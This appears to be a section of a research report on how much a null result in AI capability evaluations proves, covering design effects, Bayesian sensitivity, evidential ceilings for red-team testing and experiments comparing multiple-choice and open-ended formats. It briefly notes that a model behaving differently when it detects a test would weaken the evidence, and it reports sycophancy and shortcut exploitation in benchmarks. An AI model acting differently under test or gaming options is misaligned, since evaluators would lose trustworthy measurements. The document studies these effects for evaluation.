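Both the rule of three and the test against chance assume that the result on each question is independent of the others. But questions in the same format can fail together for the same reason, such as an instruction the model misreads or a grader that rejects the model's style of answer. Statisticians call such a group of questions a cluster, and measure how similar results are within clusters by the intraclass correlation, ρ. When ρ is 0, knowing one result doesn't help predict the others in its cluster any better than the overall average does, and when ρ is 1, all the results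 in a cluster are the same.

A standard correction divides the number of questions by the design effect, where m is the number of questions per cluster:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The correction can be large in tests of language models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name individual people, measured an intraclass correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect is 5.9, so 2,400 answers give about as much information as 407 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looked at DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, so the test gives about as much information as 1,000 independent questions.

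The same correction applies to formats. The figures here are illustrative, not published results. Suppose the 300 failed questions are 150 fill-in and 150 open-ended, and the intraclass correlation within a format is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.2, or 30.8, which reduces the effective sample to about 10. The formula for zero successes then gives a bound of about 26% instead of 1%. If format alone determines whether the model succeeds, each format counts as a single observation, so the effective sample is 2 and the bound is 78%.

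In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the laboratory of the security company APIsec, Kaur (2026) warns that this shortcut, which uses the effective sample in a formula for independent trials, is only a rough guide. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For two formats of 150 questions, the two methods compare as follows.

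| Intraclass correlation | Effective sample | Bound from effective sample | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 36 | 8% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 53% | 26% |
| 1 | 2 | 78% | 78% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the better method gives a bound of 10%, which is still ten times the bound for independent questions. That 10% is an average over formats. In the beta distribution behind it, the model would answer more than a fifth of the questions correctly in about one format in six, so an attacker who found one of those formats would do much better than the average.

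Adding questions in the same two formats helps very little. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of human ratings of models, derives a ceiling on the effective sample size for correlated observations. The ceiling is 1/ρ per cluster, where ρ is the correlation within the cluster. If each format is a cluster and the correlation is 0.2, two formats give an effective sample of at most 10. The beta-binomial bound keeps falling as questions are added, but very slowly. Going from 150 to 15,000 questions per format lowers it from 10% to about 4.5%, while the bound for independent questions would fall from 1% to 0.01%.

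An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a model that fails every question, because its results don't vary within or between formats. They have to estimate it from other models that succeed on some of the questions, and assume that it also holds for the model that failed.

### How many formats would be enough

An evaluator may want to know how many formats would reveal the ability, rather than the average success rate. The evaluator can use the zero-success formula for this by counting each format as one trial. As another illustrative calculation, suppose the evaluator draws formats at random from a defined set and asks enough questions in each to find out whether it reveals the ability.

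| Formats tried, none revealing the ability | Upper bound on the share of revealing formats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even if just over three quarters of all formats would reveal the ability, an evaluator who drew two at random would still see the model fail both 5% of the time. The evaluator would need failures on 29 formats, with no successes, to bring the 95% upper bound on that share below 10%, and on 59 to bring it below 5%.

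Two formats also give almost no information about how much formats differ. An estimate of the variance between k formats has k − 1 degrees of freedom, so with two formats it depends on a single difference. If a model scores 10% in one format and 20% in the other, the average is 15% with a standard error of 5 points. With one degree of freedom, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either way, or about 64 points, which covers every score from zero to 79%. With ten formats it would extend 2.3 standard errors, and with many more, about two.

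In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) tested corrections of this sort in simulations where each person had written several texts. The confidence intervals were accurate only if the analyst adjusted both the effective sample and the degrees of freedom. An evaluator who reduces 300 questions to an effective sample of 10, but then treats those 10 as separate sources of information, has not adjusted the degrees of freedom.

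This reasoning assumes that formats are drawn at random, which is doubtful. Nobody has a list of all formats, and it is unclear what counts as a separate one. Multiple choice with four options and multiple choice with five could be two formats or one. An evaluator could reach 29 formats with trivial variations like these, but they would tend to fail together, so the 10% bound would be meaningless.

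Evaluators also choose formats on purpose. Multiple choice, for example, is popular because it is cheap to score, which has no obvious connection to how well it reveals an ability. Generalizability theory treats some conditions as random and others as fixed. Messing counts the judge models in an evaluation as fixed because researchers usually pick them deliberately and don't want to generalise to a population of judges. Formats are picked deliberately too, but someone claiming that a model lacks an ability does want to generalise beyond the formats tested. That claim needs formats drawn at random, and evaluators don't usually choose them that way.

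Choosing the formats deliberately could make the evidence either weaker or stronger than the table suggests. If the evaluator picks only formats that demand much more than the knowledge, two failures are weaker evidence than they would be with randomly drawn formats. Failure on a single format can be strong evidence that the model would also fail on harder ones, if the evaluator has good reason to think that format is the easiest for this model. Someone who relies on two formats needs to justify those two in particular, because the number of formats alone is very weak support.

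An attacker needs only one format that reveals the capability, but even a good random sample of formats only bounds the share that do. If that bound is 10% and there are many possible formats, many could still reveal the capability.

### Sensitivity and Bayes' rule

Another approach starts from the models that have the ability and asks how many of them the evaluation would catch. Sensitivity is the probability that an evaluation reveals an ability when the model has it. Bayes' rule combines it with the evaluator's belief before the test. If models without the ability never pass, the probability that the model has the ability after a null result is:

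prior × (1 − sensitivity) / [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior)]

With a prior of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.6, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, and the denominator is 0.2 + 0.5, or 0.7. One null result therefore lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 0.50 to 0.29. That is real evidence against the capability, but 29% is still too high for a developer to call it absent.

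How much a second format with the same sensitivity helps depends on how often it misses the same able models as the first. If the two formats' failures are independent, both miss an able model with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, and the probability that a model that fails both has the capability falls from 0.29 to 0.14. If the second format misses exactly the same models as the first, that probability stays at 0.29. If it detects 30% of the able models that the first missed, the probability is 0.22.

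Two formats are independent in the sense that matters here if, among models that have the ability, those missed in one format are no more likely to be missed in the other. Results across all models will still agree to some extent because some models have the ability and others don't, and that agreement is harmless. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes the same effect of mixing two groups, in a study of AI models that repeatedly judged whether answers were correct. Two of the judging models appeared to have unusually correlated verdicts when the analysis mixed correct and incorrect answers, but the difference disappeared when it treated them separately.

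The table shows how the probability that the model has the ability depends on the sensitivity and the prior. Each cell gives this probability after one null result, then after two independent ones.

| Sensitivity of each format | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09, then 0.01 | 0.47, then 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.29, then 0.14 | 0.78, then 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.41, then 0.33 | 0.86, then 0.82 |
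| 0.05 | 0.49, then 0.47 | 0.90, then 0.89 |

A prior of 0.9 might be reasonable for a new model whose weaker predecessors already had the ability. If the sensitivity is 0.6, such a model would still be more likely than not to have the ability after two independent null results.

An evaluator can't work out the sensitivity from the null result itself, and has to measure it with positive controls, which are models known to have the ability. The evaluator also has to test both formats on the same controls, because if each format has a sensitivity of 0.6, an evaluator can't tell from those figures alone whether the formats miss the same models.

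### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur applies similar reasoning to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. The preprint defines an evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change belief within a fixed testing budget. For a run of zero harmful outputs, the calculation compares two hypotheses: that the model produces harm at an unacceptable rate p_u, or at a lower, acceptable rate p_s. The likelihood ratio is

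Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the odds after the test. A value of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a smaller value is stronger evidence of safety. With 520 prompts, an unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable rate of 1 in 2,000, Λ is 0.77. Even odds that the model is unsafe would fall only to 0.77 to 1, which is a drop in probability from 50% to about 44%.

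Solving for n gives the number of prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]

Kaur sets the threshold τ according to how bad each kind of error would be. Someone who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs τ to be 0.01. If the acceptable harm rate is half the unacceptable one, the evaluation then needs 915 prompts for an unacceptable rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. For a sufficiently rare harm, the required number exceeds any budget, and Kaur concludes that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the harm rates are assumptions.

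Kaur reports that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. This doesn't show that a clean test outweighs a demonstrated failure, because both results favour the safer hypothesis. The two hypotheses being compared predict about five harmful outputs and about three, so a single harmful output is fewer than either predicts.

The most useful part of the preprint replaces harm rates with two properties of the testing procedure. Let q₁ be the probability that one trial of the procedure elicits the harm from a model of the unsafe kind, and q₀ the same probability for a model of the acceptable kind. After n independent null results,

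Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

How well a testing procedure distinguishes between the two kinds of model matters more than how many times it is repeated. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one campaign that finds nothing divides the odds by 9. At the earlier example's rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it takes about 4,400 failed prompts to do the same. If q₁ is 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85, even five failed campaigns divide the odds by less than 8. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, failed campaigns don't change the odds, however many there are.

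Kaur stresses that a whole campaign counts as one trial. If a tester sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply, counting them as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

The preprint makes a stronger claim elsewhere. It compares a model that can produce a harmful output under some elicitation procedure with one that can't under any, and states that a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever n is". If that were right, no run of failures could be evidence that a model lacks a capability.

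Kaur's own formula contradicts this as a general claim. A model that lacks the ability never succeeds, so q₀ is 0 and the ratio becomes (1 − q₁)^n. This ratio is close to 1 only if the evaluation as a whole has almost no chance of revealing the ability. With a sensitivity of 0.6, a single null result gives a ratio of 0.4, as in the Bayesian example. Even if an able model succeeds on only 1 prompt in 1,000, the ratio falls to 0.59 after 520 independent failures and to 0.05 after 3,000.

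The claim is right about procedures that can't reveal the ability at all. Some models may have an ability that never shows in multiple choice. For those models, q₁ is 0 in that format, and adding more multiple-choice questions would leave the ratio at exactly 1. The evaluator therefore can't establish that the ability is absolutely absent. But for a claim about users with stated resources, the evaluator can choose procedures like those the users would try and measure how often these procedures reveal the ability in positive controls.

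That measurement applies to the new model only if the ability would show in it as readily as in the controls. Kaur notes that if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the figure from the controls is too high and the null result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

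## Studies that correlate formats across many test-takers, human and machine

An evaluator who wants to generalize a null result from one question format to another needs to know how closely scores in the two formats usually agree. Education researchers have studied this for decades, partly because people have to mark open questions by hand and schools want to know whether those questions provide enough extra information to justify the cost. More recently, researchers have run similar analyses on many language models.

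### School tests in two formats

In *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, Traub and Fisher (1977) put each of four question sets, two on mathematical reasoning and two on verbal comprehension, into three formats: written answers, ordinary multiple choice, and Coombs multiple choice, in which students cross out the options they believe are wrong. The resulting 12 tests were taken by 199 eighth-grade students. Traub and Fisher found no sign that the formats measured different things in mathematics, but in verbal comprehension the written version differed from both multiple-choice versions.

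A factor analysis of the 12 tests needed five factors. The two large ones were mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension. Only one of the three small ones looked like a format factor, and only weakly. Traub and Fisher had also tested the students' memory, willingness to take risks and ability to follow directions, but those scores did not correlate with the small factors as expected.

Later studies used the American Advanced Placement exams, which secondary-school students can take for college credit. Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991), in *Equivalence of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, tested whether the free-response and multiple-choice questions in the computer science exam needed separate factors. A single factor gave the most economical fit in both random halves of their sample. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice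 and Free-Response Items?*, found that the free-response sections in computer science and chemistry mostly measured the same proficiency as the multiple-choice sections.

Bennett and his co-authors suggest two reasons for their result. The two kinds of question may draw on overlapping processes, and a one-year course may give students little chance to become good at one skill without the other. The second reason wouldn't apply to a language model whose developer had trained it heavily on multiple-choice questions.

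Agreement between formats also depends on how people write the questions. *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2016) reviews earlier research, including a 2003 synthesis by Rodriguez in which the average correlation between formats was close to 1 when both versions had the same stem (the question text without the options). Some other studies found that a separate factor for each format fitted the data better, though the two factors still correlated at 0.74 to 0.94 in one study and at 0.94 or more in another. At a correlation of 0.74, the factors share only about 55% of their variance, so a test-taker could still do well in one format and badly in the other. A study of a ninth-grade reading test also found a factor specific to questions that needed a written answer.

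Hollingworth, Beard and Proctor (2007), in *An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment*, quote Rodriguez on whether multiple-choice and open questions measure the same thinking: "They do if we write them to do so". They tried to write their own open questions so that they would not have worked as multiple choice. In one, third-graders read two passages about squirrels and filled in a diagram comparing them. The analysis covered 3,918 Ohio pupils in grades 3 to 8. A statistical test found no significant evidence of more than one dominant ability in any grade, in either reading or mathematics.

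Like many null results about AI models, this one is weak evidence, because the two formats could have measured noticeably different abilities without the procedure detecting it. Each test had only about 20 questions, and Hollingworth and her colleagues acknowledge that at that length their procedure had too little power to reliably detect a difference if the two abilities correlated at 0.7.

Noise can also produce the opposite mistake, because unreliable marking makes formats look more different than they are. The Ohio third-grade mathematics tests had a reliability of 0.55 for multiple choice and 0.36 for open questions. Even if both sections had measured the same ability, their scores would have correlated at only √(0.55 × 0.36), or 0.44. Hollingworth and colleagues also describe earlier work on Advanced Placement exams in which the open questions correlated more strongly with the multiple-choice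 section than with each other.

Some of the agreement between formats in large school tests comes from how developers select questions. Schult and Sparfeldt analysed the reading questions of PIRLS 2006 and the mathematics questions of TIMSS 2007, two international studies with calibration samples of 119,413 and 160,922 children. In the German samples, scores in both formats correlated with school grades at about 0.5, and the correlations differed by only 0.01 to 0.02 between formats. Test developers often drop questions that fit badly in pretests, so the remaining questions load on one factor. A team that writes questions on hazardous microbiology in two formats without pretesting them has less reason to expect such close agreement.

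### Why the ranking can hold while the scores change

Some researchers have kept the question stem the same and assigned the format at random. Schult and Sparfeldt describe two such studies from 2011, one on language and one by Kastner and Stangl on university economics. Both concluded that analysts don't need a separate measurement model for each format. Multiple-choice questions still tend to be easier than equivalent questions that need a written answer.

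These findings are compatible if the options help all students by a similar amount. A student who half remembers a term, for example, may recognise it in a list but fail to produce it. Without the options, all students would lose a similar number of marks, so their ranking would stay the same.

The formats also differ in which ability levels they measure most precisely. In the PIRLS reading test, multiple-choice questions gave more precise estimates for children near the average, while open questions were more precise for weak and strong readers. Guessing is one likely reason for the difference among weak readers, since a child who can't read the passage still gets some of the multiple-choice questions right. Schult and Sparfeldt also mention the suggestion that such tests have too few very easy and very difficult multiple-choice questions. Claims that a model lacks a capability are usually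 about the weak end of the scale, where multiple choice is less precise, and a correlation over the whole population would not reveal this disadvantage.

Open questions can, however, give less information than multiple choice in the same amount of time. For an Advanced Placement chemistry exam, researchers calculated that a middling student would need to spend about 20 times as long on essays as on multiple choice to give the same information. Answering time matters less for a language model, but someone still has to mark the essays reliably.

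### 56 benchmarks and 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied similar reasoning to existing tests of language models, which differ in content as well as format. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 about capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 about safety, such as bias and refusal. They dropped eight benchmarks that separated the models poorly or ranked them unreliably, which left 48. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure and compared how they rank the models. If the benchmarks measure those concepts, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. All of the tests had a single turn and automatic scoring, so the results don't cover long dialogues or agent tasks.

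Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models consistently. Many safety benchmarks did not, and some pairs with the same label correlated negatively. The team doesn't take this as proof that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several dimensions.

Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. For each pair of benchmarks, the team fitted two Rasch-type models to the AI models' answers to individual questions, one with a single ability for both benchmarks and one with a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two predicted held-out answers, measured by the probability of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one. Using separate abilities raised this probability by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by only 0.011 for one reasoning and one knowledge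 benchmark. A strong correlation between two biology benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that they measure biology.

The method can distinguish different concepts. The improvement was 0.062 for tests of refusing harmful requests paired with tests of refusing harmless ones. Models that do well on the first kind tend to do badly on the second.

Desai and colleagues also looked for method variance. In tests of social bias, a benchmark's gender scores agreed more with its own race scores than with other benchmarks' gender scores. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they estimated how much a shared concept and a shared scoring format each contribute to the correlation between two benchmarks. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free text that must match a reference answer, and free text that another AI model judges. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format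 and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only benchmarks judged by an AI model from all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero.

That second result is weaker evidence of a format effect than it appears. In the team's list of scoring rules, every reasoning and comprehension benchmark compares the answer with a reference, while AI judges score every refusal benchmark except one. Dividing the benchmarks by whether an AI judge scores them is therefore nearly the same as dividing them into refusal and capability benchmarks, so the regression has little data for distinguishing a format effect from a difference in content.

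The one exception is SGBench-mcq, a refusal benchmark in multiple-choice form. It groups with the other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with the other refusal benchmarks, and correlates at about 0.5 with a test of law-school reasoning. The shared format could explain this. But picking the safe option from a list may also be a different skill from declining a harmful request, in which case changing the format changed what the benchmark measures. Although SGBench-mcq and the law-school test produce fairly similar overall rankings, two abilities predicted the answers to their individual questions better than one. A shared format probably inflates agreement between benchmarks, but this design doesn't show by how much.

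Four of the benchmarks that Desai's team discarded give more direct evidence that a format can hide an ability. The team compared its scores with those in HELM, an earlier collection of benchmark results, for the three models that appear in both. HELM's testers had shown each model some worked examples, while Desai's team showed none. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.74 on ten other benchmarks but only 0.25 on these four, which required free text to match a reference answer exactly. On one of the four, called Dyck, Llama-2-70B gave no answer that the scorer could mark.

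Another of the four was bAbI, whose prompt required a one-word reply even though 52 of its 1,000 questions needed a two-step route, such as "west north". On those 52 questions, 47 of the 53 models scored zero. The formula for independent failures would put each of those models' success rate below 6%, but a model that followed the instruction could not have got any of them right. Some of the 47 may have been unable to find the route, but the scores can't show which. A correlation would not have exposed the fault either, because questions that nearly every model fails hardly affect the ranking. The team found it by checking against HELM and reading the answers.

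### A general factor in multiple-choice scores

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed far more models, 4,395 from a public leaderboard, on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. Adjusting for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), lowered this to 0.48. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by the factors, and larger models scored higher on it.

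Kearns considers this factor a proxy for size, not an ability, and proposes a model in which size influences several abilities. The three largest factors in that model account for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns credits the inclusion of size for removing the dominant factor. However, the thesis also describes a version without size that, like the proposed model, corrects scores for guessing and relates ability to score with a curve instead of a straight line. Its three largest factors account for almost the same percentages, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the dominant factor seems to have come mostly from assuming that multiple-choice percentages rise in a straight line with ability.

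Neither analysis could have detected a format effect, because all 19 tasks are multiple choice. The harness takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can't fail to give an answer. If some models are better than others at choosing among options in any subject, that skill will raise all their scores together and appear as part of a general factor. Kearns acknowledges that the results may not hold for open-ended questions.

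### Where the variance in scores comes from

Generalizability studies split the variance in scores among its sources instead of looking for factors. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) did this for about 350,000 scores that AI judges gave to open-ended answers. On questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat assistants, differences between the systems accounted for only about 4.5% of the variance in scores on a general scale from 0 to 5. The rest came from the questions, the judges, their interactions and noise.

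Judges also disagree about particular systems, so using a single judge limits the reliability of the scores in the same way as using a single format, however many questions the evaluator adds. Anand estimated this limit for MT-Bench at 0.60 with a panel of nine judges, and at 0.80 with only the six that were current models.

The scoring rules affected this limit as much as the choice of judges. On the same prompts, the limit rose from 0.62 to 0.80 when judges followed MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and give reference answers for some subjects. In a smaller experiment where judges only had to pick the better of two answers, the limit was 0.99, though they favoured whichever answer came first.

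An evaluator who compares multiple-choice answers with open answers scored by a judge changes both how the model responds and how its responses are scored. A poor correlation between the two sets of scores may therefore come from the judge rather than the model.

Messing found that most of the uncertainty in MMLU, which is graded with an answer key rather than a judge, came from the choice of questions. The interaction between questions and models accounted for 10.5% of the uncertainty, which means that different questions were hard for different models. Averaging over many models would hide these differences.

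Neither study measured how models' scores change when the same questions appear in another format. Anand's systems wrote open answers, and Messing kept the answer format fixed within each analysis. So neither estimates the model × format variance, which an evaluator would need to predict how far a model's result in one format applies to another format.

### Few models, many of them related

Related models give a less precise estimate of the correlation between formats than the same number of independent models would. The 53 models in the benchmark study belong to 31 families, and models in a family share much of their design and training. If two formats correlated at 0.5 across 53 independent models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.27 to 0.68. If each family counted as a single observation, the interval would widen to between 0.18 and 0.73. Desai's team allowed for the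 similarity within families by resampling whole families when they calculated their intervals.

The larger samples have the same problem. Sühr and colleagues pointed out that many of the thousands of models on the leaderboard Kearns used are variants of a few originals. Anand's 42 main systems are 14 models with three sets of prompts each. Models from different developers also learn from much of the same internet text, so they may share a weakness in a particular format. If every model has the weakness, it will appear in the analysis as a property of the questions.

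The correlation between formats also depends on how widely the test-takers vary in ability. Suppose a model's score in each format is the sum of its general ability and a format-specific part with a variance of 10. If the sample runs from tiny models to the largest, general ability might have a variance of 90, and the two formats would correlate at 90 / (90 + 10), or 0.90. Among the leading models alone, general ability might have a variance of only 10, and the correlation would be 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.50. The effect of the format is equally large in both samples, but the correlation is higher in the first because general ability varies more.

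In Anand's data, narrowing the range to ten leading models reduced the share of variance due to differences between systems to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets of questions. Dangerous-capability evaluations mostly concern new models near the top of the range, so a correlation from a wide sample will usually overstate how well the formats agree for these models.

Desai and her colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability from their correlations. They suggest that future studies could subtract the dimension along which the models differ most. Doing so might reveal format effects that general ability had hidden, but it would also remove part of the format effect if most of the benchmarks share a format.

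### From a population to one model

Correlations also depend on test-takers getting different scores. Desai's team discarded benchmarks on which the best model scored barely above the median. They meant this to catch tests that had become too easy, but the rule would also remove a test that nearly every model fails. The evidence that formats agree therefore comes from tests on which some models do much better than others. A claim that a model lacks a capability often rests on a test where the model gets almost nothing right and there may be no stronger model to compare it with.

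Even a high correlation in a suitable sample can hide an exception. Suppose 53 models rank in the same order in two formats, except for one model that comes last in multiple choice and first with open questions. The rank correlation is still 0.89, but an evaluator who tested that model only in multiple choice would have judged it the least capable of the 53 when it was the most capable.

The high correlation makes such a model unlikely, and an evaluator can reasonably take that into account. But the correlation describes models whose developers had no particular reason to make them perform differently in the two formats. A model trained to refuse hazardous questions may refuse to write an answer but still pick the right option, or the reverse. The evaluator can only find that out by giving this model the same questions in both formats.

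## Experiments that change the format, tools or scoring for the same model

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same 220 questions in two formats, multiple choice and open-ended. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each model answered every version twice, once directly and once through software that sent it the whole question three times and then had it combine its replies, for a total of 4,400 answers.

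### Multiple choice against open answers

The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers, averaged over the five models and both set-ups.

| Test | What a high score means | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The model does not simply agree with the user's opinions | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
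| BBQ | It avoids social stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | It knows how AI models work | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | It has general academic knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The models did better with open answers on all three tests of safety behaviour but worse on general knowledge. An evaluator therefore can't convert a score from one format to the other by adding a fixed number of points.

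Three of these tests measure how a model tends to behave and the other two cover harmless knowledge, so none measures a hazardous capability. The MMLU test is the closest to a capability evaluation, and every model scored 7 to 11 points higher on it in the multiple-choice format.

On sycophancy, the effect of the format depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
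|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |

GPT-5.2 comes first in multiple choice and Opus 4.6 comes first with open answers. Each percentage comes from only 70 questions, so its margin of error could be as wide as 12 points, but the difference between a shift of 33 points in one model and 3 in another is hard to attribute to chance. Generalizability theory calls this model × format variance, which the studies of many models had not measured. Applying the average shift of 19.6 points to GPT-5.2 would give a badly wrong estimate.

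The scoring changed along with the format. A program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open answers. A lenient judge could raise the open-ended scores even if the models behaved the same way in both formats. Two findings are weak evidence against this. The same judge marked the open answers about AI, where the two formats gave almost equal scores, and an audit of 30 open answers to BBQ, also by an AI model, found no verdicts that were too lenient. But there were only ten questions about AI, so the 95% interval for that difference runs from −16 to +15 points, and the judge had separate instructions for each test. Gringras acknowledges that blinded human re-scoring would be a stronger check, and presents the results as differences between whole procedures. An evaluator could partly separate the effects of format and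 scoring by having the same judge mark the multiple-choice answers too.

Gringras fixed the design of this experiment before collecting the data but did not pre-register it (publish the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance). The experiment grew out of a larger, pre-registered study of the software around the model. Opus 4.6 also built much of the testing software, so Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built by another model.

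### Why answer options raise scores

Guessing and faulty rewriting explain part of the difference on MMLU, and could together account for most of it. If a model guesses evenly among the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 85.4% corresponds to knowing 80.5% of the answers, which is only 4.3 points above the open-ended score. Three of the 50 questions, as rewritten, made sense only with the options in view. Excluding those three reduced the difference in the direct set-up from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

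Answer options also let a test-taker work backwards. A student who doesn't know how to solve a cubic equation can still solve x³ − 6x = 9 when given the options 1, 2, 3 and 4, by trying each number and finding that 3 fits. A test-taker can also reach the right answer by ruling out the other three options, without being able to explain why it is right.

Some cues in multiple-choice questions have nothing to do with the subject being tested. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that the options in many questions from prominent benchmarks reveal a lot about the correct answer. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, cite an extreme case in which a simple decision tree scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA without using the questions. Researchers have also found such shortcuts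 in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

Raman and his co-authors tested 25 open models on 15 benchmarks and varied whether, and when, the model saw the answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they had to answer without them. The difference was even larger for reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before they answer.

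To allow for guessing, Raman and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored without the options if it had also guessed on every question it got wrong:

adjusted score = 0.75 × score + 0.25

A score of 50% becomes 62.5%. Even after this adjustment, the reasoning models tended to do better when given the options. Another possible explanation is that the model works out a slightly wrong answer and then picks the nearest option, but this happened in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

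Raman and colleagues then tested directly whether the models were answering by elimination. They replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct", which became the right answer in a quarter of the four-option questions, so always choosing it would score no better than chance. The reasoning models first worked out an answer without seeing any options and then chose from the altered list. Most of them scored 10 to 20 points lower than with the original options. When the original right answer had been removed, DeepSeek-R1 70B chose "No other option is correct" 58% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Raman and colleagues concede that the altered questions may also be harder for other reasons.

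This makes multiple choice a poor guide to how well a model would answer an ordinary user. But inflated scores are less of a problem for a claim that the model lacks a capability, because failure on the easier format suggests failure on the harder one. The developer whose model got 53 out of 200 could reasonably make this argument if nothing about multiple choice lowered the model's score.

### When options lower scores

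The smaller models that Raman and colleagues tested tended to do worse with answer options than without them. A likely reason is that the wrong options were plausible. For several of the mathematics and programming tests, they came from wrong answers that 60 open models had given. Three such options could mislead a weak model that might have reached the right answer on its own. Raman and colleagues warn against treating a small model's poor multiple-choice score as proof of a fundamental lack of ability.

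Reordering the options can also change accuracy, by between 13% and 75% in earlier work that Gringras cites. The multiple-choice version of the sycophancy test shows the model the answer that would please the user, which is one possible reason models chose it so often. Similarly, in a dangerous-capability evaluation, a model trained to be cautious could choose whichever option sounded safest.

Raman and colleagues could use only questions with short answers that a program can check, and their largest model had 72 billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 may be less easily misled by wrong options, or better at exploiting them.

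### When a model answers one format and refuses the other

Changing the format of hazardous questions can also change whether the model answers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) used the chemistry part of WMDP, which has about 400 multiple-choice questions. The question writers chose knowledge relevant to weapons but phrased it harmlessly enough that models almost never refuse to answer.

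Bowen's team had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone planning an attack might ask. They kept the 39 requests that a filter classified as unsafe. An AI judge then assessed whether four models complied with them.

| Model | Correct in multiple choice | Complied with the open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 55% | 10–15% |
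| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 45% | 10–15% |

Bowen and colleagues wanted to measure safeguards, not knowledge, so the last column doesn't show whether the answers were correct. But it does show how an evaluator would be misled by using the open-ended version as a knowledge test. If refusals were marked wrong, o1 could score at most 15%, although it answered at least 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. GPT-4o could score up to 50%, so it might appear to know far more chemistry than o1, even though the two did about equally well in multiple choice.

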